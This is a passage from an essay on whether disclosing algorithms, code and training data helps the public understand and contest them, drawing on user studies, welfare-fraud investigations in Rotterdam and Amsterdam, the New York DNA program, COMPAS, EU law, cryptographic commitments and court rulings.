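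Notices about training data have had more promising results. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) wrote plain-language notices describing how the data was collected, which groups of people it included, and what problems it had. These notices were far more specific than the four broad categories in the summary OpenAI published under California's law. Anik and Bunt showed them to 27 people, 18 of whom had no experience of machine learning.

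Each person read about four systems. Two of them, one that recommended bail decisions and one that recognised facial expressions, had notices that revealed obvious problems with the data, such as small samples and poorly balanced groups. The notices for the other two, one that assessed student applications and one that recognised speakers, described fairly balanced data. On a trust scale from 6 to 42, the median score was 26.5 for the systems with flawed data and 31 for the others. In interviews, 22 people said their trust depended on what a notice contained, while the other five said the existence of a notice was enough to raise it.

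This suggests that ordinary readers can use information about data to decide which systems to trust. But people may also be warier of a computer that recommends bail than of one that recognises voices, whatever data it learned from. Anik and Bunt could have separated the two effects by giving some participants a notice about balanced data for the bail system. They also didn't include a group that saw no notices, so the study doesn't measure how much people would have trusted the systems without them.

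A shorter document may be easier to use without being better understood. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a one-page-style card summarizing an AI system's risks and benefits with a longer report, in a study with 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people. Developers gave the card an average usability score of 67 and the report 59. One ordinary participant liked getting what they needed from the card without asking a technical person whether they had understood it. Usability scores don't measure whether that participant had in fact understood it. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions.

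### Small models and readers with little at stake

Most of these experiments used models or documents much simpler than those a developer of a large language model would publish. The apartment formula had at most eight inputs and the admissions model had fifteen. Participants saw charts or short texts that the researchers had made from the models, rather than a repository with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The results therefore probably overstate what the same readers would learn from the raw files.

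Researchers also paid many of the participants to look at material that most people would never open, which again makes disclosure seem more effective than it would be in practice. But the participants had little reason to study it closely, whereas a person who has lost her benefits might spend weeks on a document that a Mechanical Turk worker reads for five minutes. In Anik and Bunt's interviews, 11 of the 27 participants said they would read a notice more carefully if the system mattered more. Only a study of people contesting real decisions could show whether they read more carefully and whether it helps them.

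Participants with the two-fact apartment formula could also see six facts that it ignored, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that this may have made the model look too simple. People might have followed it more closely if they had known that the other facts would barely improve its predictions.

### Reading with an AI assistant

People who can't read code, whom critics of disclosure assume to be the majority, can now ask an AI assistant to read it for them. Bekavac and Mayer used several versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to help audit X's code. An assistant can help experts do searches that would take far too long by hand. People who can't read code can ask it the same questions, but they can't check its answers against the code the way Bekavac and Mayer did.

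AI assistants seem to make technical material feel clearer. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explain a model's decisions, with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The written explanations raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

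Truss and colleagues didn't test whether people had understood the charts correctly, so a clear but wrong explanation might have had the same effect. They cite earlier research in which an AI system gave people correct advice with incorrect explanations. The participants picked up faulty reasoning from the explanations and kept using it after the system was gone.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested understanding by interviewing nine people about charts explaining a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally read the charts correctly when the charts contained the answer to a question. When they didn't, participants often made up an answer without noticing, a mistake that readers of any disclosure could make. For example, one kind of chart showed how an applicant's score would change if a single fact about them changed.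 People used its shape to judge how much that fact had contributed to the current score, which the chart can't show.

Giving people more charts didn't reliably correct their misreadings, and neither did a chatbot that found the right chart for each question. People got the new information but still didn't know their first reading was wrong. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first explained why the current chart couldn't answer the question and then showed them a chart that could.

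In a study of 316 people, some used a chatbot and others saw only a chart and a short note. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The chart contained the answer to only four of the questions, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The chatbot's users recognised these six significantly better. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because they had to ask the chatbot at least ten questions and spent about six minutes longer on the study.

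This is good evidence that an assistant can teach people the limits of what they are reading. But Xuan and colleagues had given their assistant a guide to what each kind of chart can and can't show, and standard software calculated the numbers the assistant presented. A general assistant reading an unfamiliar repository may have no such guide. Neither this experiment nor the one by Truss and colleagues tested people's understanding of source code, which is usually much longer than a chart and may depend on missing files.

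An assistant could correct some common misreadings of X's code, such as the idea that copying a link is worth forty likes. It couldn't supply what X withheld, such as the trained ranking model. It might guess at what is missing, and a reader who can't follow the code would have trouble telling that guess from something the assistant found in the code.

Published code can also mislead an assistant. If it mistook a leftover rule from 2023 for part of the current feed, it might confidently tell a reader that X favours subscribers and cite a real line of code as evidence.

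Readers can check some answers without knowing how to program. If an assistant reports that the village bank refuses everyone who earns less than 18, they can run the published program with incomes of 17 and 19 and compare the results. They can also ask another company's assistant the same question, although both assistants may make the same mistake. The choice of assistant matters most when its maker has an interest in the answer. For example, someone who asks Grok to explain X's feed relies on a model from xAI, the company that published the code.

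## Journalists and scholars as readers for the public

Few people will ever read a model's code, with or without an AI assistant, but many will read an article by somebody who has. Defenders of disclosure can therefore accept that publication teaches most citizens nothing directly, and still argue that it helps the public understand. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some people can read the disclosed material.
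2. The material answers questions that black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, cannot.
3. These readers report what they find in plain language.
4. The public can reasonably rely on the reports.

Journalists and scholars who examine algorithms for the public are the critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman thought any accountable algorithm needs. Four investigations of systems that help officials judge people show how far the premises hold.

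### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The model took in 315 facts about each person and produced a score between 0 and 1, and each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Investigators made some of them show their bank statements and visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

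To examine a welfare surveillance algorithm, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe what the city released in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The city first sent the training code, a list of variables, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. The reporters got the trained model about a year later. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent a web page of charts instead. In the page's code, the reporters found the real records behind the charts, without names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened.

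The model has 500 decision trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions, so a person might have to answer 4,500 questions to work out one score by hand. The reporters experimented with the model instead. To isolate the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. The women were 1.25 times as likely as the men to get a high-risk score. In the unaltered data, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but when only gender changed, the gap was almost 0.02. Other differences between the men and women had offset part of the effect. Using the same method, the reporters found that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

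These were black-box tests, since the team changed inputs and compared outputs. Rotterdam could have allowed them by letting the reporters query the model without giving them a copy. But some findings depended on having the files. The training data covered 12,707 people, and only 52 of them were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. Age affected the score more than any other factor, and young people scored highest. A tester could have discovered this age effect from outputs, but not that the training data included so few young people.

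Even with these files, the reporters couldn't tell whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often than others, because the city withheld the results of past investigations. Those results wouldn't have fully settled the question, because they came from a mix of random checks, anonymous tips and checks on whole categories of people, and so partly reflect whom officials had chosen to investigate.

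Rotterdam accepted that the model was biased and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions, but it had already stopped using the model. In 2021 Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's court of audit, had warned in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that a variable standing in for low literacy could bias the results, and the city suspended the model that year. In January 2023 the city was still developing a replacement, which Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) called hard to explain both fully and briefly to the average resident. The city later dropped the replacement, according to a statement quoted in council questions to Gemeente Rotterdam. The journalists may have influenced that decision, but they can't have caused the suspension, because they published two years after it.

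### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When Lighthouse asked Amsterdam for similar material in 2023, the city handed it over at once. Amsterdam was developing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and was confident it was fair. Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city had also chosen a type of model designed to make its predictions easier to understand.

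European privacy law stopped the city from sharing the records of real applicants, so the reporters wrote tests for officials to run on them. The officials sent back totals for groups such as women, parents and people without Dutch citizenship. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that the city could have made the numbers up, although nothing suggested it had. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

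The first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city changed the weights of past cases in the training data. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among applicants who had not. In tests on earlier applications, the gap almost disappeared.

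In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications and found bias in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce. The alderman in charge stopped the project in November 2023, by which time it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

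The city's own monitoring had already led it to stop Smart Check when the reporters' articles came out in June 2025. The reporters confirmed the city's main results, but they also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that the correction for nationality had made this worse. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a spokesperson told them that the city's bias analysis hadn't considered whether applicants had children.

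Smart Check suggests that disclosure doesn't necessarily reveal how a system will behave. Its builders had all the code and data and a model chosen for its clarity, but they didn't foresee the reversal. The reporters, who also had the model, could describe the reversal but not fully explain it. The evidence for it came from the outcomes of real applications, which the city never published.

### A DNA program in New York

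New York City's medical examiner's office wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people, and used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases from 2011 onwards. The program, which was not a machine-learning system, calculated how many times more probable the evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if a stranger had. It worked out this ratio for each of several places in the DNA and multiplied the results.

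For over five years, defence teams asked for an expert to review the code and were refused. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to show it to Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, on condition that he kept it secret. Adams found an undisclosed step in which the program could leave a DNA location out of the calculation if the variants there had a very high combined frequency in the population.

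Suppose three places give ratios of 10, 5 and 0.2. The last ratio points away from the suspect, and the product of all three is 10. If the program drops the last ratio, the product is 50, and the evidence against the suspect looks five times as strong.

ProPublica asked the judge to lift the secrecy order, and posted the code online after she agreed in October 2017. Researchers could then measure the hidden step's effect. In *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019), the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews and colleagues, including Adams, examined samples from the office's own validation study. The step affected 104 of 439 samples, or 24%, and skewed the results towards including people whose DNA wasn't in the sample. By then, the office had moved to a different program for new cases.

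Of the four cases, this one best supports the premise that people can learn things from disclosed material that they can't learn from outputs. A defence lawyer who saw only the final ratio had no reason to suspect that the program had left out part of the evidence. Adams found the problem with restricted access, and publication allowed other people to check and discuss it. The case provides much less evidence about model weights, because the step was in code that one programmer had written and another could read.

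### COMPAS without its code

ProPublica's best-known investigation of an algorithm, its 2016 study of COMPAS, did not use the system's source code. American courts use COMPAS to estimate a defendant's risk of re-arrest. Through a public records request, ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and then looked up who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who were not charged, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

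Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a rating meant much the same for Black and white defendants. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were later charged again. Both sets of figures were correct and came from the same records.

The disagreement turned out to be mathematical. Suppose a score flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested, in each of two groups of 100:

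| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 60 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 36 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 24 | 12 |
| Not rearrested | 40 | 70 |
| Share of those not rearrested who are flagged | 60% | 17% |

The score is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure, but far harsher on group A by ProPublica's. Several researchers, including Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician who later reviewed the design of the Rotterdam experiment, proved that any imperfect score will produce this conflict if the groups are rearrested at different rates. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested.

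Amsterdam had the same problem. Among applicants who had done nothing to deserve investigation, its first model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch had been flagged wrongly.

The code for COMPAS would have let anyone check whether its scores depended on race, though it would not have settled which measure of fairness courts should care about. ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores and concluded that race made a difference even among people of similar age and criminal record. Cynthia Rudin objected that the model assumed too simple a relationship between age and the score, so race might appear to matter even if COMPAS didn't depend on it.

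The four cases compare as follows.

| Case | What was disclosed | Who read it | What only the disclosed material could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Code and model file, on request; training data, by accident; no results of past investigations | Lighthouse Reports and WIRED | That the model had learned about people under 27 from 52 examples |
| Amsterdam | Code, documents and several versions of the model; totals from tests on real applicants | Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw | How correcting one bias changed the errors for other groups |
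| Forensic Statistical Tool | Source code, to one expert and later to everyone | A defence expert, ProPublica and academics | That the program sometimes dropped evidence |
| COMPAS | Scores and later arrests, but no code | ProPublica, Northpointe and academics | That the errors differed by race; nothing certain about the formula |

Readers found something important in each kind of material. The searches of LAION-5B and Books3 are further examples for training data, and Li and Gao's simulation of X's feed is another for source code. People can therefore learn things from disclosed material that they can't learn from black-box tests. But the records of what happened to people were at least as useful as the code. The Rotterdam reporters had the whole model but couldn't calculate its error rates, whereas ProPublica could calculate those of COMPAS from such records without having the model.

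### How few people do this work

Some people can read the material, but there are very few of them. Of the 176 algorithm audits in the review that Bekavac and Mayer cite, only one inspected source code. This must be partly because outsiders seldom get any code to inspect. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023), a reporter who covers benefits software says he usually doesn't even ask for code or training data, because American agencies treat them as trade secrets. The non-profit EPIC had spent several years requesting records about one fraud-detection product and still didn't know all of the product's inputs.

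Even when code is public, reading a large system takes skill and months of work, and somebody has to pay for it. X's code had been public for more than three years before Bekavac and Mayer's audit appeared, and most writing about the 2025 version had been informal posts. The Rotterdam investigation took two years, and the team then spent six months with WIRED turning it into articles.

Rotterdam's model wasn't famous or unusual before the investigation, which counts against the objection that the few people able to read such systems study only famous ones. Lighthouse chose it because the city was willing to share it. Choosing systems this way creates a different distortion, because the authorities that cooperate get the bad publicity. Michigan, by contrast, had used a fraud-detection system with an error rate of 93%, and ten years after the system's launch a lawyer for people it had accused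 told Feathers he still wasn't sure he had seen the actual algorithm.

Even in Rotterdam, the close study of one model reveals little about the city's other algorithms. A later audit identified more than 60 algorithms that might carry risks, while the city's public register listed 20, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI deel 2*. At the national level, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* reported in December 2026 that the Dutch benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm, a year and a half after the national auditor had found serious flaws in it. The agency uses it to offer parents help before they run up debts, but the auditor feared that what parents say in confidence could end up in fraud investigations.

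### When the findings arrive

Rotterdam used its model to select people for four years before suspending it, and the public didn't get a full account until the sixth year. New York's DNA program had been used in more than a thousand cases before an outside expert first saw its code. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor, told Feathers that the big question about such systems is how to know what is happening "before it's too late".

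A much smaller disclosure before a system is used might solve this, though disclosing more afterwards wouldn't. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that people could have identified the biases in Rotterdam's model before the city used it, by examining its categories in the light of the history of Dutch welfare. They may be too confident, since a list of variables doesn't show whether each one will raise or lower a score. But anyone who read the list could have asked why the city planned to judge people by their command of Dutch, their neighbourhood and the length of their last relationship.

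In Amsterdam, early disclosure gave the people affected by a model some influence over its design but no power to stop the experiment. In 2021 officials presented the model, Smart Check, to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Members wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them, and did not read its code. Their objections led the city to use fewer variables and to remove age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights, but the city went ahead.

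### Whether the public can rely on the reports

A newspaper reader can't repeat the Rotterdam experiment but has good reasons to trust its main results. Lighthouse had outside specialists review the method, and it published its code with an artificial dataset that resembles the real one, so others can rerun the tests. The city confirmed the findings, even though it had strong reasons to dispute them. ProPublica also published its data on COMPAS, which let critics challenge its conclusions quickly. Readers can rely on a report with much more confidence when the journalists behind it have disclosed their own work.

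Summaries deserve more caution than the studies behind them. Rotterdam's algorithm chose about 1,000 people a year to investigate, but Feathers, a specialist who admired the journalists' investigation, wrote that the city had used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. Van Schie and colleagues credit the journalists with ending the model's use, as does the 2025 article on Amsterdam, but Rotterdam had suspended it in 2021.

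The original story also simplified. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a reprint of the WIRED article, quotes an expert who called the model "essentially random guessing". But in the city's own evaluation, which the reporters had, the model was 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. That may still not be accurate enough to justify searching someone's home.

To produce some of their most striking numbers, the reporters combined traits that they already knew would raise a score. For example, they found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. This result shows how the model could affect a person with all of those traits, but it is weak evidence of the usual difference between a migrant and anyone else. The reporters explain this clearly in their methodology, but far fewer people will read it than the article.

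### What a reader of the Rotterdam story could do

A reader who only takes a newspaper's word that an algorithm is biased has learned a fact about it but doesn't yet understand it. A good report can give readers more than that conclusion, and we can judge how much more by whether they can predict, explain and contest what the algorithm does.

The WIRED article lets readers *predict* a few cases. It starts with a typical 30-year-old man who was born in Rotterdam and ranks 16,815th out of 30,000, where anyone above 27,000 risks investigation. It then changes him step by step into "Sara", an invented single mother:

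| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

This implies that Sara would have stayed below the line by 242 places if she had been able to pay her bills. But such a narrow margin means little, because the ranks are estimates. The reporters didn't have the scores of all 30,000 recipients, so they generated random ones using an average and a spread supplied by the city.

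Readers would also go wrong if they applied these steps to other people. The same trait can raise one person's score and lower another's, because it sends them down different branches of the trees. Averages can mislead too. The article reports that parents are more than twice as likely as non-parents to be rated high risk, but most of the difference came from other things that parents tend to have in common. When the reporters changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child made people just 1.09 times as likely as average to be flagged.

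For better predictions, a reader can use *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a website that runs the city's real model. Visitors fill in a form with all 315 facts, and can then change any of them and run the model again. Judging by Cheng and colleagues' experiment, this may teach a patient visitor more than the article does. The website exists only because the reporters obtained the model file.

Readers can *explain* the model in outline. They know that it combines 500 decision trees and that it was trained on past investigations that included hardly any young people. They also know that any caseworker comment was coded as 1 and an empty field as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results".

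Explaining a particular score is much harder. The website can print the conditions that led to a score. One sample lists well over a hundred for a score of 0.6661, including one on the number of outgoing phone calls last year. The list shows what the program did, but not which conditions mattered most. The site's maker wanted to show how opaque the model was, and doubts that such a system can ever be satisfactorily explained. Readers also couldn't learn why the city had accepted these variables, since the court of audit found that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices.

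The story is most useful to people who want to contest what the city did. A 25-year-old woman could object that the model was based on almost no evidence about people her age. A migrant could cite the Netherlands Institute of Human Rights, which considers it indirect discrimination to treat people as high-risk because of their language. Neither would need to follow any of the model's decision trees, and neither would have had the evidence before the investigation.

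People called in for a check would still have to know that the model had picked them. Rotterdam also chose people at random and by category, and Rekenkamer Rotterdam found that a person called in couldn't see what part the algorithm had played. Asking the investigator might not have helped. Under the city's plans for the replacement model, the official carrying out a check wouldn't know how the person had been selected either.

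## Regulators, courts and access without publication

The Rotterdam reporters got their files because the city cooperated. A regulator with legal powers can get records without the operator's cooperation, including records too sensitive to publish. If officials can examine a system in private, publishing it may be unnecessary.

De Laat (2017) concludes in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that, for now, only oversight bodies should normally see everything about how an organisation collected its data, built its model and uses the model to make decisions. He thinks people affected by a decision should get a full explanation of it. His default is to show everything to everyone, but he considers four objections. Publication might expose private data, help people cheat, or make companies lose their lead over competitors, and it might achieve little because even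 experts can't interpret many models.

### Four reasons for keeping the public out

De Laat accepts that none of these objections applies to a simple ranking of hotels. The reviews are meant to be public, the formula is a weighted sum, and a hotel that learns cleanliness counts will clean its rooms. A model that predicts who will repay a loan is different because it relies on indirect signs, such as how people use their credit cards.

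Privacy is a good reason not to publish training data about people. De Laat fears that such data would leak to companies that trade in it, so he would let oversight bodies request whole datasets and let individuals see only their own entries. But privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold the rest of a system. At the village bank, which lends to anyone earning at least 18, neither the code nor the cutoff identifies a borrower. Large language models are a harder case, because they can memorise parts of their training text in their weights.

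Gaming a system means changing a sign the system uses without changing what the sign is supposed to reveal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 taxpayers are cheating, and the tax office audits everyone who claims a certain deduction. If 40 cheats and 60 honest people claim it, 40% of the audits catch a cheat, compared with 5% if the office chose people at random. If the office then publishes its rule and 30 of the 40 cheats stop claiming the deduction, it audits 70 people and catches ten, or 14%.

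How much damage gaming does depends on which signs a model uses. Kroll and colleagues explain that people have a reason to alter a sign when they would gain more than they lose by doing so. Cancelling a credit card is easy, earning more is hard, and nobody can change their age. An operator could therefore publish a model that uses only signs that are hard to fake. It could also choose some people for audit at random, so that a cheat who has read the rule still can't be sure of avoiding one. Gaming is a strong objection to publishing a tax office's warning signs, but a weak one to publishing a program that checks who qualifies for a benefit, since applicants can already read in the law what they have to show.

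De Laat also worries about stigma. If an airport published a model that treated a religion as a warning sign, travellers might become more suspicious of everyone who belonged to it. This is the least convincing of his reasons, because secrecy wouldn't stop officials from searching members of that religion and would deprive those members of evidence they could use to object. His alternative of removing such traits or correcting for their effects is better, although Amsterdam's welfare model shows that a correction can go wrong.

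He doesn't find the competition objection persuasive. He thinks companies could prosper with open models, as some do with open-source software, if they were better and faster than their rivals. But few companies agree, so he proposes private inspection as a compromise they might accept. This is a reason to accept restricted access when companies won't publish, but it doesn't show that restricted access is better than publication. The compromise would also affect governments, because many public agencies buy their software from companies.

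That models are hard to interpret is no reason to give access to officials rather than the public. In boosting, a common technique, a program trains a model for 25 to 50 rounds, each time giving more weight to the examples it got wrong, and then adds up the results. An inspector would find that sum as hard to interpret as any other expert would. De Laat proposes using models that people can read, or at least developing ways to explain the others. He accepts that if models became readable and hard to game, it would make sense to open them to everyone, though companies would first have to give up their claims to secrecy.

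### What European regulators may demand

Two European Union laws give officials access of the kind de Laat wants. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and children, among other things. It lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks. The AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people for credit or welfare benefits.

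| Law | Who may look | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Everyone | The main criteria of a recommender system, in plain language |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(3) | Regulators | An explanation of how a platform's algorithms work and how it tests them |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Approved researchers | Non-public data they need to study the listed risks |
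| AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | Documentation and, for an evaluation, the model itself, possibly with source code |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Documentation and training data; source code if other checks aren't enough |

Article 27 is the only one of these provisions that gives the public anything to read, and it doesn't require much detail. A platform could probably comply by saying that it considers how likely a user is to reply to a post, without disclosing how much weight it gives that likelihood.

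Researchers may be able to request source code under the Digital Services Act. The Act doesn't mention it, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that nothing in Article 40(4) excludes it. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. The detailed procedure took effect only at the end of October 2025, so researchers have had little time to find out what they can obtain through it.

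The Commission can also order large platforms to give it access to their databases and algorithms. In January 2025 it demanded X's internal documents on its recommender system and any recent changes to that system. It told X to keep documents about future changes until the end of the year, and asked for access to some of X's technical interfaces.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. It said the blue checkmark, which people could buy, misled users about whether accounts were genuine. It also found fault with X's public register of advertisements and with the obstacles X created for researchers who wanted data that was already public. The fine did not concern X's ranking code. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and extended its inquiry into X's recommender system to cover the switch to a Grok-based one. If researchers need a regulator's help to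 collect public posts, a right to request confidential code may take a long time to become useful.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can request a developer's documentation on a general-purpose model. If that isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It gained these enforcement powers only in August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the material officials collect this way is confidential where it contains trade secrets or source code.

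Under the Act, national authorities may demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to check compliance and have found that tests and documents aren't sufficient. Checking tests and documents first makes sense for systems that learn, because their code contains little of what they have learned.

### Proving that a rule was applied without revealing it

An inspector who has read a rule still doesn't know whether the operator follows it. Kroll and colleagues describe how an operator could prove to everyone that it follows the rule while keeping the rule secret.

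Their method starts with a *cryptographic commitment*. The village bank could take the file that contains its rule, add a long random number called an opening key, run both through a hash function such as SHA-256, and print the result in a newspaper. Nobody could work out the rule from the printed string. Without the random number, a reader could hash the rule with cutoffs of 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched. If a court later ordered the bank to reveal the file and the key, anyone could check that the bank hadn't changed the file by hashing both again and comparing the result with the printed string.

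However, a commitment proves very little until somebody opens it. The bank might have sealed a blank page, or it might refuse to hand over the key. A *zero-knowledge proof* solves this problem by showing that the sealed contents have a certain property without revealing anything else about them. In one of Kroll and colleagues' examples, two millionaires at lunch agree that the richer one should pay. They can use such a proof to find out who is richer without either learning what the other is worth.

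A small calculation shows how it is possible to prove something about a sealed number. Suppose the bank seals its cutoff in January and again in February, and wants to prove that it hasn't changed. This time it makes its commitments with a formula:

commitment = the remainder when 2^cutoff × 3^key is divided by 23

With a cutoff of 18, a January key of 1 gives a commitment of 16, and a February key of 3 gives 6. The bank publishes both commitments and the fact that the February key is larger by 2, but keeps the cutoff and the keys themselves secret. If the cutoff is the same in both months, multiplying the January commitment by 3², or 9, and taking the remainder after dividing by 23 should give the February one. Anyone can check that 16 × 9 = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6. Customers still can't tell what the cutoff is, because every possible cutoff would produce 16 with some key.

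With numbers this small, a dishonest bank could change the cutoff and then find a matching false difference between the keys. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

To prove that it applied its rule to a particular applicant, the bank would make three commitments:

- A contains the rule, which is to accept anyone who earns at least 18.
- B contains the applicant's data, an income of 17.
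- C contains the decision, a refusal.

It would then publish a proof that applying A to B gives C. The calculation is much longer than the one above, but anyone can check it without opening the commitments. The bank could give the applicant the keys to B and C, so she could see her real income and the answer she received in them. If the bank used the same A for everybody, she would know that her neighbours had faced the same rule. If she sued, a court could order the bank to open A.

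Similar methods can prevent an official from rerunning a visa lottery until a friend wins. Kroll and colleagues suggest calculating each applicant's result from a random number that the agency sealed in advance, another that the applicant wrote on the form, and an identifier such as a social security number. Once the forms are in, rerunning the program gives the same winners. But an official could still tell a friend the agency's number, and the friend could try different numbers before submitting the form until one won. To prevent this, the agency could add a number drawn in public after the deadline, for example by rolling dice.

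These methods can prove that an operator followed a rule, but not that the rule is a good one. If the bank refused everyone whose surname began with S, it could prove that it did so consistently. An operator can also prove some facts about the rule itself, such as that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were different. But someone has to think of each property before it can be proved. Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias but didn't check whether it treated applicants with children differently, and a cryptographic proof could have had the same gap.

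A proof doesn't show that the data were correct either. If a clerk enters an income of 17 as 11, the bank can still prove that it correctly refused an applicant with an income of 11. Most people couldn't check the mathematics and would have to rely on cryptographers. But any cryptographer could check it without the bank's permission, which is an advantage over inspection by a single regulator.

### A formula for a customer and code for a watchdog

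An Austrian customer was refused a phone contract, and the company that had scored her called its method a trade secret. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told her only that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting". An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she needed much more, including the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate.

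The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list. It held that an explanation is meant to let a person challenge the decision, which she can't do effectively unless she understands the reasons for it. It therefore didn't accept a bare formula as an explanation, but it also held that a company must explain the decision even when the calculation is complicated.

The formula could still be useful to someone else, who could check the company's explanation against the real calculation. The customer had good reason to doubt that explanation, because the score the company had sent her didn't fit the phone operator's refusal. The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law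 doesn't allow this. The result resembles de Laat's proposal, except that a judge may pass some or all of the material on to the customer.

In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ruled on what a watchdog may see of BOSCO, a government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. An energy company enters an applicant's details, and the program reports that the person meets the conditions, doesn't meet them, or can't be checked. It gives no reasons when someone doesn't qualify.

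Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's source code to find out whether the program applied the law correctly. In 2019 Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and the test results but not the code. Civio lost in court in 2021 and again in 2024, and won in September 2025.

The government had relied on copyright and security. It argued that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach sensitive records showing, for example, that an applicant was disabled or had suffered gender-based violence. The Supreme Court answered that the code contained no personal data. It accepted that publishing code makes a program's flaws more dangerous, but said this is true of every program, so the argument would rule out access to any code. Outside scrutiny can also help people find and fix flaws, and Spain had published the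 code of its Covid contact-tracing app. Copyright carried less weight than usual, because it exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and the state had made BOSCO to carry out a public duty.

The Tribunal Supremo also held that a description of how the program worked wasn't enough, because Civio couldn't use it to check in detail whether the instructions matched the law. This is consistent with the European ruling, because a rejected applicant needs an explanation she can follow and a watchdog needs the code to check whether that explanation is true.

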